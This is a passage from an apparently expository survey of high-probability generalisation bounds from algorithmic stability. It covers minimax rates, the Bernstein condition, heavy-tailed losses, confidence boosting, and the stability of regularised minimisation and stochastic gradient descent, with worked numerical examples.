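A variable that is at least u with probability e^(−p) has a p-th moment norm of at least u/e. The lower bound therefore applies to moments too. Together with the upper bound by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen and the fact that the gap never exceeds L, it gives the minimax rate, the largest possible value over all γ-stable algorithms, distributions and losses between 0 and L:

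largest ‖Gen(S)‖ₚ is of order min{ L, γp + L√(p/n) }, for p from 2 to cn.

If γ is above L/n, the sampling term is larger until p reaches L²/(γ²n), and the stability term is larger from there until it reaches L at p = L/γ. With n = 10,000 and L = 1, the crossover is at p = 1 for γ = 0.01 and at p = 100 for γ = 0.001. A value of p = 100 corresponds to δ below 10⁻⁴³.

This is consistent with the 2018 bound of Feldman and Vondrak, even though their stability term, √(γL log(1/δ)), grows more slowly than log(1/δ). With p = log(1/δ), γp exceeds √(γLp) only when p > L/γ, where γp is already larger than L, the maximum possible gap. The minimum of L and γp therefore never exceeds √(γLp). With L = 1 and γ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the two compare as follows.

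| p | δ = e^(−p) | min{L, γp} | √(γLp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 1 | 2 |

Feldman and Vondrak asked whether their bound was tight. Its stability term has the right order when log(1/δ) is close to L/γ and is too large otherwise.

### What tightness means here

The rate is tight up to constants among bounds that use only n, L, γ and δ, but the constants are still far apart. The coefficient of γ log(1/δ) is about 90 in the upper bound, which is about 60,000 times the lower bound's coefficient of 3/2048 when p equals one of the levels. Dewasurendra did not try to optimise the lower-bound coefficient.

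The constants also limit what the theorem implies at ordinary confidence levels. For δ above about 10⁻⁷, p is below 16 and the proof does not use the rare features. It relies on the memory term, which stays at γ/4 if γ is at most L/2. The guaranteed contribution of the features exceeds γ/4 only when p is above about 171, which means δ is below about 10⁻⁷⁴. The bound does grow logarithmically, but the proof leaves room for much better bounds at the values of δ that people use.

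The learning problem is also highly artificial. Every label is zero, so a model that always predicts zero would be perfect, yet this algorithm has a true risk of L/2 however much data it gets. The number of features grows exponentially with n. Dewasurendra shows that any collection of independent features with this kind of threshold must contain at least e^(n/64) features to cover the confidence levels in his construction, but he does not claim that every construction needs that many. It remains open whether an algorithm with few features can have the same tail.

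*Tight* can also describe a bound for a single algorithm. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a bound tight if it stays close to the algorithm's true risk on most distributions in a given family. They prove that such a bound exists for any algorithm whose loss is stable enough when several examples are removed. Their result is compatible with the 2026 lower bound, which concerns the worst algorithm with a given γ.

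Analyses of optimisers often prove that the optimiser has uniform stability γ and then apply a general theorem that uses only γ and L. The lower bound implies that any guarantee obtained this way must include a term of order γ log(1/δ), except where the cap at L applies. A particular optimiser may still have a much lighter tail, but proving this requires further information, such as the curvature of the loss or the randomness of the algorithm.

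## Sharper or wider bounds from extra assumptions

The optimal rate for uniform stability, γ log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n), must hold for every learning problem with losses between 0 and L. Extra assumptions about the problem can remove the sampling term L√(log(1/δ)/n) when the goal is to find a good model rather than to estimate its risk. Other assumptions can replace uniform stability, which fails for nearly every classifier under 0–1 loss and often fails for regression with unbounded responses.

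### Excess risk and the Bernstein condition

The excess risk of a trained model is R(A_S) − R(w*), where w* has the lowest true risk among the models the algorithm can choose. An algorithm that always returns w* has no excess risk, but its generalisation gap still varies by up to about L/√n from sample to sample.

The sample mean behaves similarly. When it predicts values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 under squared loss, with n = 10,000, its gap has a standard deviation of 0.00075 and its average excess risk is 0.0000083. A hundred times as much data would divide the gap by 10 and the excess risk by 100. Most of the gap arises because the training values happen to be slightly more or less spread out than the population. This difference in spread changes the training loss of every nearby prediction by almost the same amount, so it hardly affects which prediction has the lowest training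 loss.

A proof about excess risk can therefore compare two models on the same examples. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, use the Bernstein condition. It requires a constant B such that for every model w there is a best model w* with

E[ (ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(w*, Z))² ] ≤ B ( R(w) − R(w*) ).

Under this condition, a model whose true risk is close to the minimum must also have nearly the same loss as w* on most examples.

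Losses that are Lipschitz and strongly convex satisfy the condition. A loss is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as (μ/2)‖w‖². If the loss is also G-Lipschitz, the left-hand side is at most G²‖w − w*‖². By strong convexity, the excess risk is at least (μ/2)‖w − w*‖², so the condition holds with B = 2G²/μ. In the sample-mean example, G = 2 and μ = 2, which gives B = 4.

The condition is much weaker when two very different models are almost equally good. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the only candidates are "always 0" and "always 1". Their 0–1 losses differ on every example, so for the worse candidate the left-hand side is 1 but the excess risk is only 2ε. B must then be at least 1/(2ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks to 0. At ε = 0 both candidates are best, so w* can be w itself and the condition holds.

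For a γ-uniformly stable algorithm that minimises the training risk, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A_S) − R(w*) ≤ c ( γ log n + (L + B)/n ) log(1/δ),

where c is an absolute constant. If the algorithm does not quite reach the minimum, the bound also includes its shortfall. For strongly convex losses γ is at most 4G²/(μn), so the excess risk is of order (G²/(μn)) log n log(1/δ). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked in 2009 whether a rate near 1/n was possible with high probability in this setting. In the two-candidate example, ε = 1/√n would make B/n equal to 1/(2√n), and the advantage over the usual rate would disappear.

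### How the sampling errors cancel

The proof separates the part of the gap that comes from sampling from the part that comes from instability.

1. Let A′ be the model that the algorithm would return on an independent sample. Up to a remainder, the gap is the true risk of A′ minus its average loss on Z₁, …, Zₙ, with both averaged over A′. This main part is an average of n independent terms. The remainder has a p-th moment norm of order γp log n, by the moment inequality of Bousquet and colleagues.
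2. The excess risk also includes the sampling error of w*, with the opposite sign. Combining the two leaves an average of the differences ℓ(A′, Zᵢ) − ℓ(w*, Zᵢ).
3. By the Bernstein condition, the variance of each difference is at most B times the expected excess risk, E. Bernstein's inequality limits the deviation of their average to about √(BE log(1/δ)/n) + L log(1/δ)/n.
4. For any η > 0, √(ab) ≤ ηa + b/η. The square root is therefore at most a small multiple of E plus a term of order B log(1/δ)/n. Solving first for E, and then returning to the tail bound, gives the theorem.

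The factor log n enters only in the first step. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved the same moment inequality without it, so using their version also removes log n from the excess-risk bound.

In *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain even faster rates, up to log²n/n², for smooth Lipschitz losses under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a relative of strong convexity that does not require the loss to be convex. These assumptions alone do not guarantee that rate. The sample mean satisfies all of them when the values are bounded, yet its expected excess risk is exactly σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the values. This is of order 1/n² only if σ² is of order 1/n.

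### Small risks and second-order differences

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also tighten the bound on the gap itself, without the Bernstein condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, Gen(S) is at most of order

γ log n log(1/δ) + √( L R(A_S) log(1/δ)/n ) + L log(1/δ)/n.

A non-negative loss with a small mean also has a small variance, so the sampling error shrinks with the true risk. For a model with a true risk of 0.01, the last two terms add up to 0.0026, compared with 0.021 for the usual sampling term (with L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants). The bound can be restated with the training risk in place of the true risk. But fitting the training data more closely often makes an algorithm less stable, so a smaller sampling term may come with a larger γ.

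Maurer's 2017 paper *A Second-Order Look at Stability and Generalization* gave an earlier variance bound. It relies on second-order differences, which measure how much replacing one example alters the effect of replacing another:

f(S) − f(Sⁱ) − f(Sʲ) + f(Sⁱʲ),

where Sⁱʲ has both examples replaced. For a sum of separate terms, this is zero. If f is the square of the mean of n numbers between 0 and 1, one replacement changes f by at most 2/n, while the second-order difference is at most 2/n². With n = 10,000, these limits are 0.0002 and 0.00000002.

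When second-order differences are small, the effect of one example hardly depends on the others. The conditional variances in Freedman's inequality then stay close to their means, so the bound can use the typical variance instead of the worst-case one. Uniform stability alone does not ensure this, because it allows second-order differences up to twice as large as the effect of a single replacement. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy note that Maurer's result needs considerably stronger assumptions than theirs, including a loss that depends on the parameters through a linear prediction.

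### A separate constant for each position

Some algorithms are much more sensitive to certain positions in the sample than to others. Fan and Lei's 2024 paper *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms* replaces γ with a constant γᵢ for each position i, while still taking the maximum over samples and test points. Repeating the nested-halving proof with these constants replaces γ in the stability term with their root mean square, √((γ₁² + … + γₙ²)/n).

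A weighted average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 might give half of the total weight to the last 100. Under squared loss, γᵢ is then at most 0.01 for those 100 positions and about 0.0001 for the rest. The root mean square is 0.001, a tenth of the largest constant. If the order of the examples does not affect the output, all the γᵢ are equal, so the root mean square equals the largest constant and does not improve the bound.

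### Why average stability cannot give an exponential tail

Averaging over samples can hide a rare but complete failure. Suppose every label is 1 and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. An algorithm predicts 1 everywhere unless the first training input is below 10⁻⁶, in which case it predicts 1 on the training inputs and 0 everywhere else. When this happens, the gap is 1, because the training error is zero and every new prediction is wrong. On all other samples the gap is 0.

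Replacing the first example changes the loss at a fresh test point with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and replacing any other example never changes it. The mean change is therefore at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the L2 norm of the change is 0.0014. Both are small for n = 1,000. The gap equals 1 with probability 10⁻⁶, so any valid bound for a slightly smaller δ must be at least 1. Yet using the L2 norm as γ in the optimal rate would give a bound of only about 0.14 at δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants.

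Assuming stability on the replaced example does not help, because the change in loss there also has a tiny mean and L2 norm in this case. A logarithmic dependence on δ therefore requires another way to handle rare samples. One can assume that these samples are exponentially rare, assume that high moments are also small, or change the algorithm so that it detects a failure.

### Exponentially rare exceptions

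Kutin and Niyogi use an extension of McDiarmid's inequality to functions that usually change little. Suppose replacing one example never changes f by more than b, and changes it by more than c with probability at most η, over a random sample and a random replacement. If c = λ/n and η = exp(−Kn), for constants λ and K, then

P( |f(S) − E[f(S)]| ≥ t ) ≤ 4 exp( −t²n/(40λ²) )

for large enough n and for t below a limit that depends on b, λ and K. McDiarmid's inequality would give 2 exp(−2t²n/λ²) if the changes never exceeded c, so allowing exceptions makes the deviation about nine times larger.

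The Doob martingale shows why exponentially rare exceptions have little effect on the bound. Each step averages the changes in f over the later examples, so it is at most c plus b times the conditional probability of an exception. By Markov's inequality, this conditional probability is below √η for all but a fraction √η of the possible earlier examples. When η = exp(−Kn), √η is negligible.

Kutin and Niyogi apply the inequality to the gap by combining cross-validation stability with overlap stability. Overlap stability requires that replacing one training example rarely changes the average loss on the other n − 1 by more than β. Cross-validation stability keeps the expected gap small and also prevents large changes in the true risk, apart from rare exceptions. Overlap stability limits changes in the training risk in the same way. Together, the two conditions give an exponential tail if β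 is of order 1/n and exceptions are exponentially rare.

The majority rule meets these requirements when 70% of labels in the population are 1. With 1,001 training labels, a random replacement reverses the prediction with probability below 10⁻³⁹. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the probability is of order 1/√n, which is far too large. Following earlier work, *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (Kontorovich, 2013) points out that the method can give exponential concentration only if the exceptions are exponentially rare.

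### Controlling high moments

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, replace the largest change in loss with moments of the change. Let β_q be the L_q norm of the change in loss at a fresh test point when one training example is removed. In the rare-failure example, the same norm for replacing an example instead of removing it is 0.0014 at q = 2 but 0.39 at q = 14, so the failure affects high moments much more. Their main assumption is roughly that β_q grows no faster than √q.

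For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the leave-one-out estimate differs from the true risk by at most about

β₁ + 4√( nβ₂² log(2/δ) ) + C log(2/δ),

where C depends on how fast the moments grow. The proof starts from the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of f(S) by the expected value of

V = Σ ( f(S) − f(S⁻ⁱ) )².

The exponential version uses the tail of V to bound the tail of f(S), and the assumption on β_q controls the tail of V.

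A bound on the training error also requires controlling the moments at the removed example. Without this condition, the nearest-neighbour rule that memorises its training labels would be a counterexample.

The bound adapts to the data distribution, and one version covers ridge regression with unbounded responses, for which γ is infinite. But it keeps the √n loss of the 2002 bound, with β₂ in place of γ. Its last term is also larger than necessary for a very stable algorithm, because C is at least of order 1/√n and multiplies log(1/δ) rather than √log(1/δ). Yuan and Li (2023), in *Exponential Generalization Bounds with Near-Optimal Rates for L_q-Stable Algorithms*, later obtained analogues of the near-optimal uniform-stability bounds under this type of assumption.

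### Confidence boosting

Another option is to accept a heavy tail for a single run and train several models. Yuan and Li (2022), in *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L2-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms*, divide the sample into K separate parts and train a model on each. They compare each model's error on its own part with its error on all the other parts, and return the model with the smallest difference.

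For a model trained on m examples, L2 stability β bounds the expected absolute gap by 3β + 2L/√m. By Markov's inequality, the model's gap exceeds e times this value with probability at most 1/e. If K models are each trained on a separate, independent part of the data, all of them exceed it with probability at most e^(−K). About log(1/δ) parts are enough for at least one model not to exceed it with probability at least 1 − δ, and the examples outside each part help to identify such a model. In the rare-failure example, the procedure can return a failed model only if the failure occurs in every part.

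With K of order log(1/δ), the average loss of the chosen model on all n examples differs from its true risk by at most of order

(1/K) ( β + L√(K/n) ) + L√( log(K/δ)/n ),

where β is now the stability for samples of size n/K. The factor 1/K appears because the model trained on only that fraction of the n examples. This is also the main cost. With 10,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁶, even the simplified argument above needs 14 parts, leaving about 714 training examples for each model. The model with the smallest difference may also have a high error, although Yuan and Li give a modified procedure with a bound on the excess risk.

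This result requires L2 stability at the replaced example as well as at fresh test points, because one-nearest-neighbour classification is stable at fresh points but can still have a large expected generalisation gap.

If the instability comes from the random seed and not from the data, the models can share most of the sample. In *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2023), Yuan and Li train K models with different seeds on a fixed share of the examples and use the rest to choose between them. They assume that when one example is replaced, the squared change in loss, averaged over seeds, is at most γ² for every sample, replacement and test point. For a single run on the whole sample, the absolute generalisation gap averaged over seeds then satisfies the 2020 bound of Bousquet and colleagues up to constants. With about log(1/δ) seeds, this bound on the average gives a guarantee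 for the one chosen model.

### Unbounded ranges

McDiarmid's inequality is useless if replacing one example can change f by an unlimited amount. Kontorovich instead lets the change depend on the distance ρ(Zᵢ, Z′ᵢ) between the old and new examples. He gives this distance a random sign and defines the sub-Gaussian diameter Δ as the smallest value for which

E[ exp(±λρ(Z, Z′)) ] ≤ exp(λ²Δ²/2) for every λ,

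where the sign is chosen by a fair coin toss. If replacing Zᵢ changes f by at most ρ(Zᵢ, Z′ᵢ), then

P( |f(S) − E[f(S)]| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t²/(2nΔ²) ).

The proof follows the usual martingale argument, but bounds the exponential moment of each step by comparing two independent draws of the same example. For bounded data, Δ is at most the largest possible distance between two draws, and substituting that distance for Δ gives a deviation twice as large as the one from McDiarmid's inequality. For standard normal data, Δ = √2. The bound then implies that the mean of 10,000 such values is within 0.046 of its expectation with probability 0.99, while the exact figure is 0.026.

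Kontorovich's application to learning has two weaknesses. It uses one constant β to limit how much the loss changes when either a training example or the test point moves. The loss usually varies noticeably between test points, so β cannot shrink with n. The 2013 version also bounds the expected gap by β²Δ²/2, which cannot hold in general. Halving the loss halves both β and the gap but divides this bound by four, so if the gap is positive, repeated halving eventually makes the bound smaller than the gap. The exchange argument gives the valid bound β E[ρ(Z, Z′)].

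Separate constants solve the first problem. If a replacement changes the loss by at most βρ(Zᵢ, Z′ᵢ), and moving the test point from z to z′ changes it by at most β′ρ(z, z′), the 2002 argument gives a deviation of at most

(2βn + β′) Δ √( 2 log(2/δ)/n ).

This still has the √n loss and requires distances whose tails are no heavier than a normal variable's. *Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (Li, Zhu and Liu, 2024) extends the approach to sub-Weibull tails, which can be heavier than exponential but still fall faster than any power law.

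### Losses with only finite moments

With even heavier tails, the dependence on δ cannot stay logarithmic. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, assume that replacing an example changes f by at most H(Zᵢ, Z′ᵢ), where H has a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 2. They prove that

P( |f(S) − E[f(S)]| > t ) ≤ c₁ n E[Hᵖ]/tᵖ + 2 exp( −c₂t²/(n E[H²]) ),

with constants that depend only on p. The proof caps each martingale step at a level proportional to t. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that any step exceeds the cap, and an exponential argument handles the capped steps. A more general martingale inequality of the same form, the Fuk–Nagaev inequality, appears in *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026).

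To see what this means for learning, suppose the loss changes by at most βH(Zᵢ, Z′ᵢ) when one training example is replaced and by at most H(z, z′) between two test points, with the p-th moment norm of H at most 1. Up to constants that depend on p, the absolute gap is then at most

β + (β√n + 1/√n) √log(1/δ) + (β + 1/n) n^(1/p) δ^(−1/p)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The table shows the two sampling terms for β = 0, p = 4 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

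| δ | Gaussian term | Polynomial term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.048 | 0.32 |

The polynomial term reflects the chance that a single very large loss dominates the average. If a loss exceeds x with probability about x^(−p), then at least one of n losses exceeds nt with probability about n(nt)^(−p). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the term in the table, n^(1/p − 1) δ^(−1/p).

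The constants are large. When p = 4 and H is constant, the Gaussian part alone allows a deviation about 44 times that of McDiarmid's inequality. The stability term contains β√n, so the bound goes to zero only if β falls faster than 1/√n.

We can avoid that second drawback if γ is finite and only the loss is unbounded. In Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's decomposition, the remainder depends on γ, p and n but not on L. Heavy tails then affect only the sum of independent terms, and the stability term stays of order γ log n log(1/δ), or γ log(1/δ) with the 2026 moment inequality.

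Lei and colleagues tested the shape of the tail by simulating 50,000 samples for ridge regression on 500 and 1,000 examples. The noise had polynomial tails with exponent ν = 2.2 or 4.4, so the squared loss had exponent ν/2. They divided the probability that the absolute gap exceeds y by the probability that it exceeds 1.5y. For large y, this ratio settled near 1.5^(ν/2), or 1.6 and 2.4, as expected for a polynomial tail. With a Gaussian tail, it would grow without limit. The squared loss has a finite second moment only for ν = 4.4, so the theorem for p ≥ 2 does not cover ν = 2.2. Ridge regression was very stable in these simulations, with β of order log n/n, so they mainly tested the sampling error and not the factor of √n in the stability term.

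## Regularised minimisation and stochastic gradient descent

Applying the tail bounds for uniformly stable algorithms to a real algorithm requires a value for γ. The calculation is short for two common families, regularised minimisation and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Regularised minimisation minimises the training risk plus a penalty on large parameters. SGD updates the parameters using one training example at a time. SGD also has an older guarantee that does not use stability and is much stronger for a single pass over the data.

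Below, a model is a vector of parameters w with norm at most r, and w* is the best such model. Unless stated otherwise, the loss is convex in w and changes by at most G per unit change in w. The numerical examples use n = 10,000 and G = r = L = 1.

### How a penalty makes minimisation stable

Regularised minimisation returns the vector w that minimises

F_S(w) = R_S(w) + (μ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty makes F_S μ-strongly convex, so moving a distance d away from its minimiser raises F_S by at least (μ/2)d². Let w and w′ be the minimisers for the samples S and Sⁱ, where Sⁱ is S with Zᵢ replaced by Z′ᵢ, and let d be the distance between them.

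1. Strong convexity gives F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (μ/2)d² and F_Sⁱ(w) − F_Sⁱ(w′) ≥ (μ/2)d².
2. When we add these inequalities, the penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 shared examples. This leaves μd² ≤ (1/n) [ ℓ(w′, Zᵢ) − ℓ(w, Zᵢ) + ℓ(w, Z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w′, Z′ᵢ) ].
3. Each of the two differences in the bracket is at most Gd, so μd² ≤ 2Gd/n and d ≤ 2G/(μn).

The loss at any test point therefore changes by at most G times this distance:

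γ ≤ 2G²/(μn).

A one-dimensional example shows that the constant 2 is the best possible. Let each training example be a sign z, equal to 1 or −1, and let the loss be −Gzw for any real w. The regularised minimiser is G/μ times the mean of the training signs. Reversing one sign moves the mean by 2/n, the parameter by 2G/(μn) and the loss by exactly 2G²/(μn). If the signs are fair coin tosses with sum T, the gap is (γ/2)T²/n, as in the quadratic example, so the gap's tail grows like γ log(1/δ).

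### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A stronger penalty makes the algorithm more stable but pulls the model away from the best fit. The penalty can raise the training risk of the chosen model above that of w* by at most μr²/2. Adding the bound γ on the expected gap shows that the expected excess risk is at most

2G²/(μn) + μr²/2.

The best choice is μ = 2G/(r√n), which makes both terms equal to Gr/√n. In the numerical example, μ is 0.02, γ is 0.01 and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02.

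So the best penalty gives γ = 1/√n when G = r = 1. For this γ, the 2002 bound is vacuous for every n, while the 2026 bound still shrinks as n grows. Someone who had only the 2002 bound would need a larger μ to get any high-probability guarantee, which would increase the bias. The table shows the results with the best μ for each bound, ignoring constants and the dependence on δ.

| Tail bound | Best μ | Excess risk | Examples needed for 0.01 |
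|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| 2018 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| 2026 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

Feldman and Vondrak derived the middle row, and the same balancing argument gives the other two.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that all this assumes an exact minimiser. Strong convexity allows some slack, because a vector whose objective is within ε of the minimum lies within √(2ε/μ) of the minimiser. But for this extra distance to stay below half of 2G/(μn), ε must be at most G²/(2μn²), or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the example. The optimiser would have to be about 80,000 times more accurate than the statistical error of 0.02 seems to require, so it is better to study the optimiser directly.

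### Two runs of SGD side by side

SGD starts from a fixed vector and repeats the step

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, Z_{i_t}),

where η_t is the step size and i_t is the index of the example used at step t. Many versions then project the result back onto the set of allowed parameters, which never increases the distance between two vectors.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, imagined running SGD on S and Sⁱ with the same starting point and sequence of indices. The two runs are identical until they use the example at position i. After that, two kinds of step can change the distance between them.

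At a step on a shared example, suppose the parameters are w and v and the gradients there are g and h. The squared distance after the step is

‖w − v‖² − 2η⟨g − h, w − v⟩ + η²‖g − h‖².

A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in w. For a convex β-smooth loss, the inner product is at least ‖g − h‖²/β. If η ≤ 2/β, the middle term is therefore at least as large in magnitude as the last one, so the distance cannot grow.

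At a step on position i, the runs use different examples. Each gradient has norm at most G, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. When the index is random, this happens with probability 1/n per step. Adding up the expected growth and multiplying by G gives

γ ≤ (2G²/n)(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

for the expected loss after T steps. The example with loss −Gzw reaches this bound too, because its gradient is always −Gz and every visit to the changed example adds exactly 2ηG to the distance.

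With a constant step size, γ is at most 2G²ηT/n. This is the bound for regularised minimisation with 1/(ηT) in place of μ, so stopping early has the same effect on stability as adding a penalty.

Hardt and colleagues also show that returning the average of all the parameter vectors instead of the last one halves the stability bound, to G²ηT/n. The classical analysis of SGD shows that the averaged model's training risk exceeds its minimum by at most r²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 in expectation. The table gives the sum of this optimisation error and the stability bound.

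| Passes | Step size η | Optimisation error | Stability | Expected excess risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.100 | 0.106 |

For smooth convex losses, ten passes over the data give a slightly better guarantee than one if the step size shrinks to match. Keeping the original step size makes the guarantee about five times worse.

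Later work relaxed the assumptions and improved the rate for problems where some model fits well. Lei and Ying's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) replaced the uniform limit G with an average-case stability measure that depends on the risks of the models along the way. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to two versions of SGD with momentum, in which each step also continues part of the previous one. For convex losses and any sufficiently large number of steps, a suitable step size gives an expected excess risk of order √(R(w*)/n), provided that R(w*), the risk of the best model, is at least 1/n. If R(w*) is 0.01 and n is 10,000, this is 0.001, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for a rate of 1/√n.

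### Strongly convex and non-convex losses

If every loss is also μ-strongly convex, a step on a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of at least 1 − ημ, for a constant η ≤ 1/β. The expected distance then follows

E[d_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − ημ) E[d_t] + 2ηG/n.

It cannot exceed 2G/(μn), where the shrinking and the growth balance. So γ ≤ 2G²/(μn) for any number of steps, the same bound as for the exact regularised minimiser. Adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss makes it strongly convex, but G must then bound the gradient of the loss and penalty together.

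Without convexity, two runs can drift apart even on shared examples, by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ per step. With η = 0.01 and β = 1, one pass over 10,000 examples could multiply an initial difference by about 10⁴³. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by letting the step size fall as c/t. They also use the fact that SGD takes a while to reach the changed example, since the probability of meeting it in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. By the time the runs separate, the steps are already small. For losses between 0 and 1, choosing the best t₀ gives

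γ ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

For β = c = 1 this is 0.028 after one pass and 0.089 after ten. The bound tends to zero as long as T grows more slowly than n^(1 + 1/(βc)). If βc = 10, this threshold is n^1.1, which for 10,000 examples is about 25,000 steps, or two and a half passes.

The step-size assumption is severe. With η_t = 1/t, the step sizes over ten passes (100,000 steps) sum to about 12, compared with 1,000 at a constant 0.01, so the parameters can hardly move after the first few hundred steps. The theorem applies to non-convex models, but only when they are trained with step sizes that would usually leave them poorly fitted.

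### Losses with kinks

The loss used by support vector machines has a kink where its slope jumps, so it is not smooth. At a kink, SGD uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the loss there and never rises above it.

A kink in the loss can make two runs of stochastic gradient descent move apart even when they use the same example. With the loss |w| and a step size of 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 have slopes of 1 and −1. One step moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

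Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed how much of this growth can accumulate. Convexity still keeps the inner product in the squared distance from being negative, so at a step on a shared example

d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² + 4G²η².

It is the squared distance that grows steadily, so T such steps contribute at most 2Gη√T to the distance itself. Steps on the changed example add a term proportional to ηT/n. For repeated passes in a fixed order,

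γ ≤ 2G²η√T + 4G²ηT/n.

| Algorithm, with n = 10,000 and one pass for SGD | Bound on γ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised minimiser, μ = 0.02 | 2G²/(μn) | 0.01 |
| SGD, smooth and strongly convex, μ = 0.02 | 2G²/(μn) | 0.01 |
| SGD, smooth and convex, η = 0.01 | 2G²ηT/n | 0.02 |
| SGD, smooth and non-convex, η_t = 1/t, β = 1 | 2√(2T)/(n − 1) | 0.028 |
| SGD, convex with kinks, η = 0.01 | 2G²η√T + 4G²ηT/n | 2.04 |

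Without smoothness, the bound is about 100 times larger. The resulting value of 2.04 is vacuous because any two models in the unit ball are at most 2 apart.

Bassily and colleagues showed that this instability can occur by constructing a problem with two kinds of example. One kind has the loss max(0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν) for a tiny ν, and the other pushes every coordinate very slightly upwards. If the sample contains only the first kind, SGD starts at zero, where the slope is zero, and never moves. A single example of the second kind lifts all D coordinates above ν. Each later step on an ordinary example then pushes a different coordinate down by η. These steps are at right angles, so after k of them the parameters have moved about η√k. The expected distance between the runs with and without the second kind of example is of order min(1, T/n)·η√T + ηT/n, which matches the upper bound from one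 full pass onwards. The construction needs at least min(T, 1/η²) parameters. Bassily and colleagues note that it also needs a fixed starting point, and leave open whether another construction would work with a random one.

Taking many more, smaller steps restores a useful bound. With T = n² and η = r/(4G√(Tn)), the expected excess risk is at most of order Gr/√n. In the example, this means 10,000 passes with a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For SGD to minimise the training risk well enough, the step sizes must add up to at least order √n. For stability, the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most of order 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, both conditions can hold only if T is at least of order n², so no other schedule can give this rate in fewer steps through this argument.

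The long schedule is also useful in private learning. Bassily and colleagues add random noise to every step to hide the influence of any one person's data. Adding the same noise to two runs does not change the distance between them, so the stability bound still holds, and the method achieves the best possible excess risk for private algorithms.

### Randomness in the order of examples

The bound for smooth convex losses averages over the random choice of indices, but a high-probability bound for one trained model requires stability for the order of indices that SGD used.

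If SGD makes K full passes, it uses every example exactly K times, whether or not it reshuffles the data. So in the smooth convex case with a constant step size, the distance is at most 2GηK for every order of the examples. The general tail bound holds for each fixed order with γ = 2G²ηK, so it also holds for a random order chosen independently of the data.

Drawing indices with replacement uses the examples less evenly. In 10,000 draws from 10,000 examples, each example comes up once on average, but some come up many times. In about 99% of orders, none comes up more than eight times, so the uniform stability constant in those orders is up to eight times its value for an example drawn once. Fan and Lei's tail bound avoids most of this increase because it uses the root mean square of the constants across positions. The constant for position i is 2G²ηNᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of times example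 i comes up. The mean of Nᵢ² is close to 2 in nearly every order, so the stability term grows only by a factor of about 1.4.

For non-smooth losses, Bassily and colleagues bound the number of repeats of any one example by its mean plus √T, and state that this bound fails with probability at most e^(−n/2). That estimate needs two corrections, neither of which matters in practice. First, it is too optimistic when T is close to n. With T = n = 10,000, a given example comes up at least 101 times with probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, whereas e^(−n/2) is below 10⁻²¹⁷¹. Second, the limit must hold for all n positions at once, which multiplies the failure probability by n.

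Combined with the 2026 tail bound, K passes over a loss with kinks give a gap of order

G²η(√(Kn) + K) log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n).

Bassily and colleagues published this with additional logarithmic factors in n, because only the 2019 tail bound was available to them.

### One pass without stability

During a single pass, the model w_t has not yet seen the example Z_t. Its loss on Z_t is therefore an honest test, and the difference

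D_t = R(w_t) − ℓ(w_t, Z_t)

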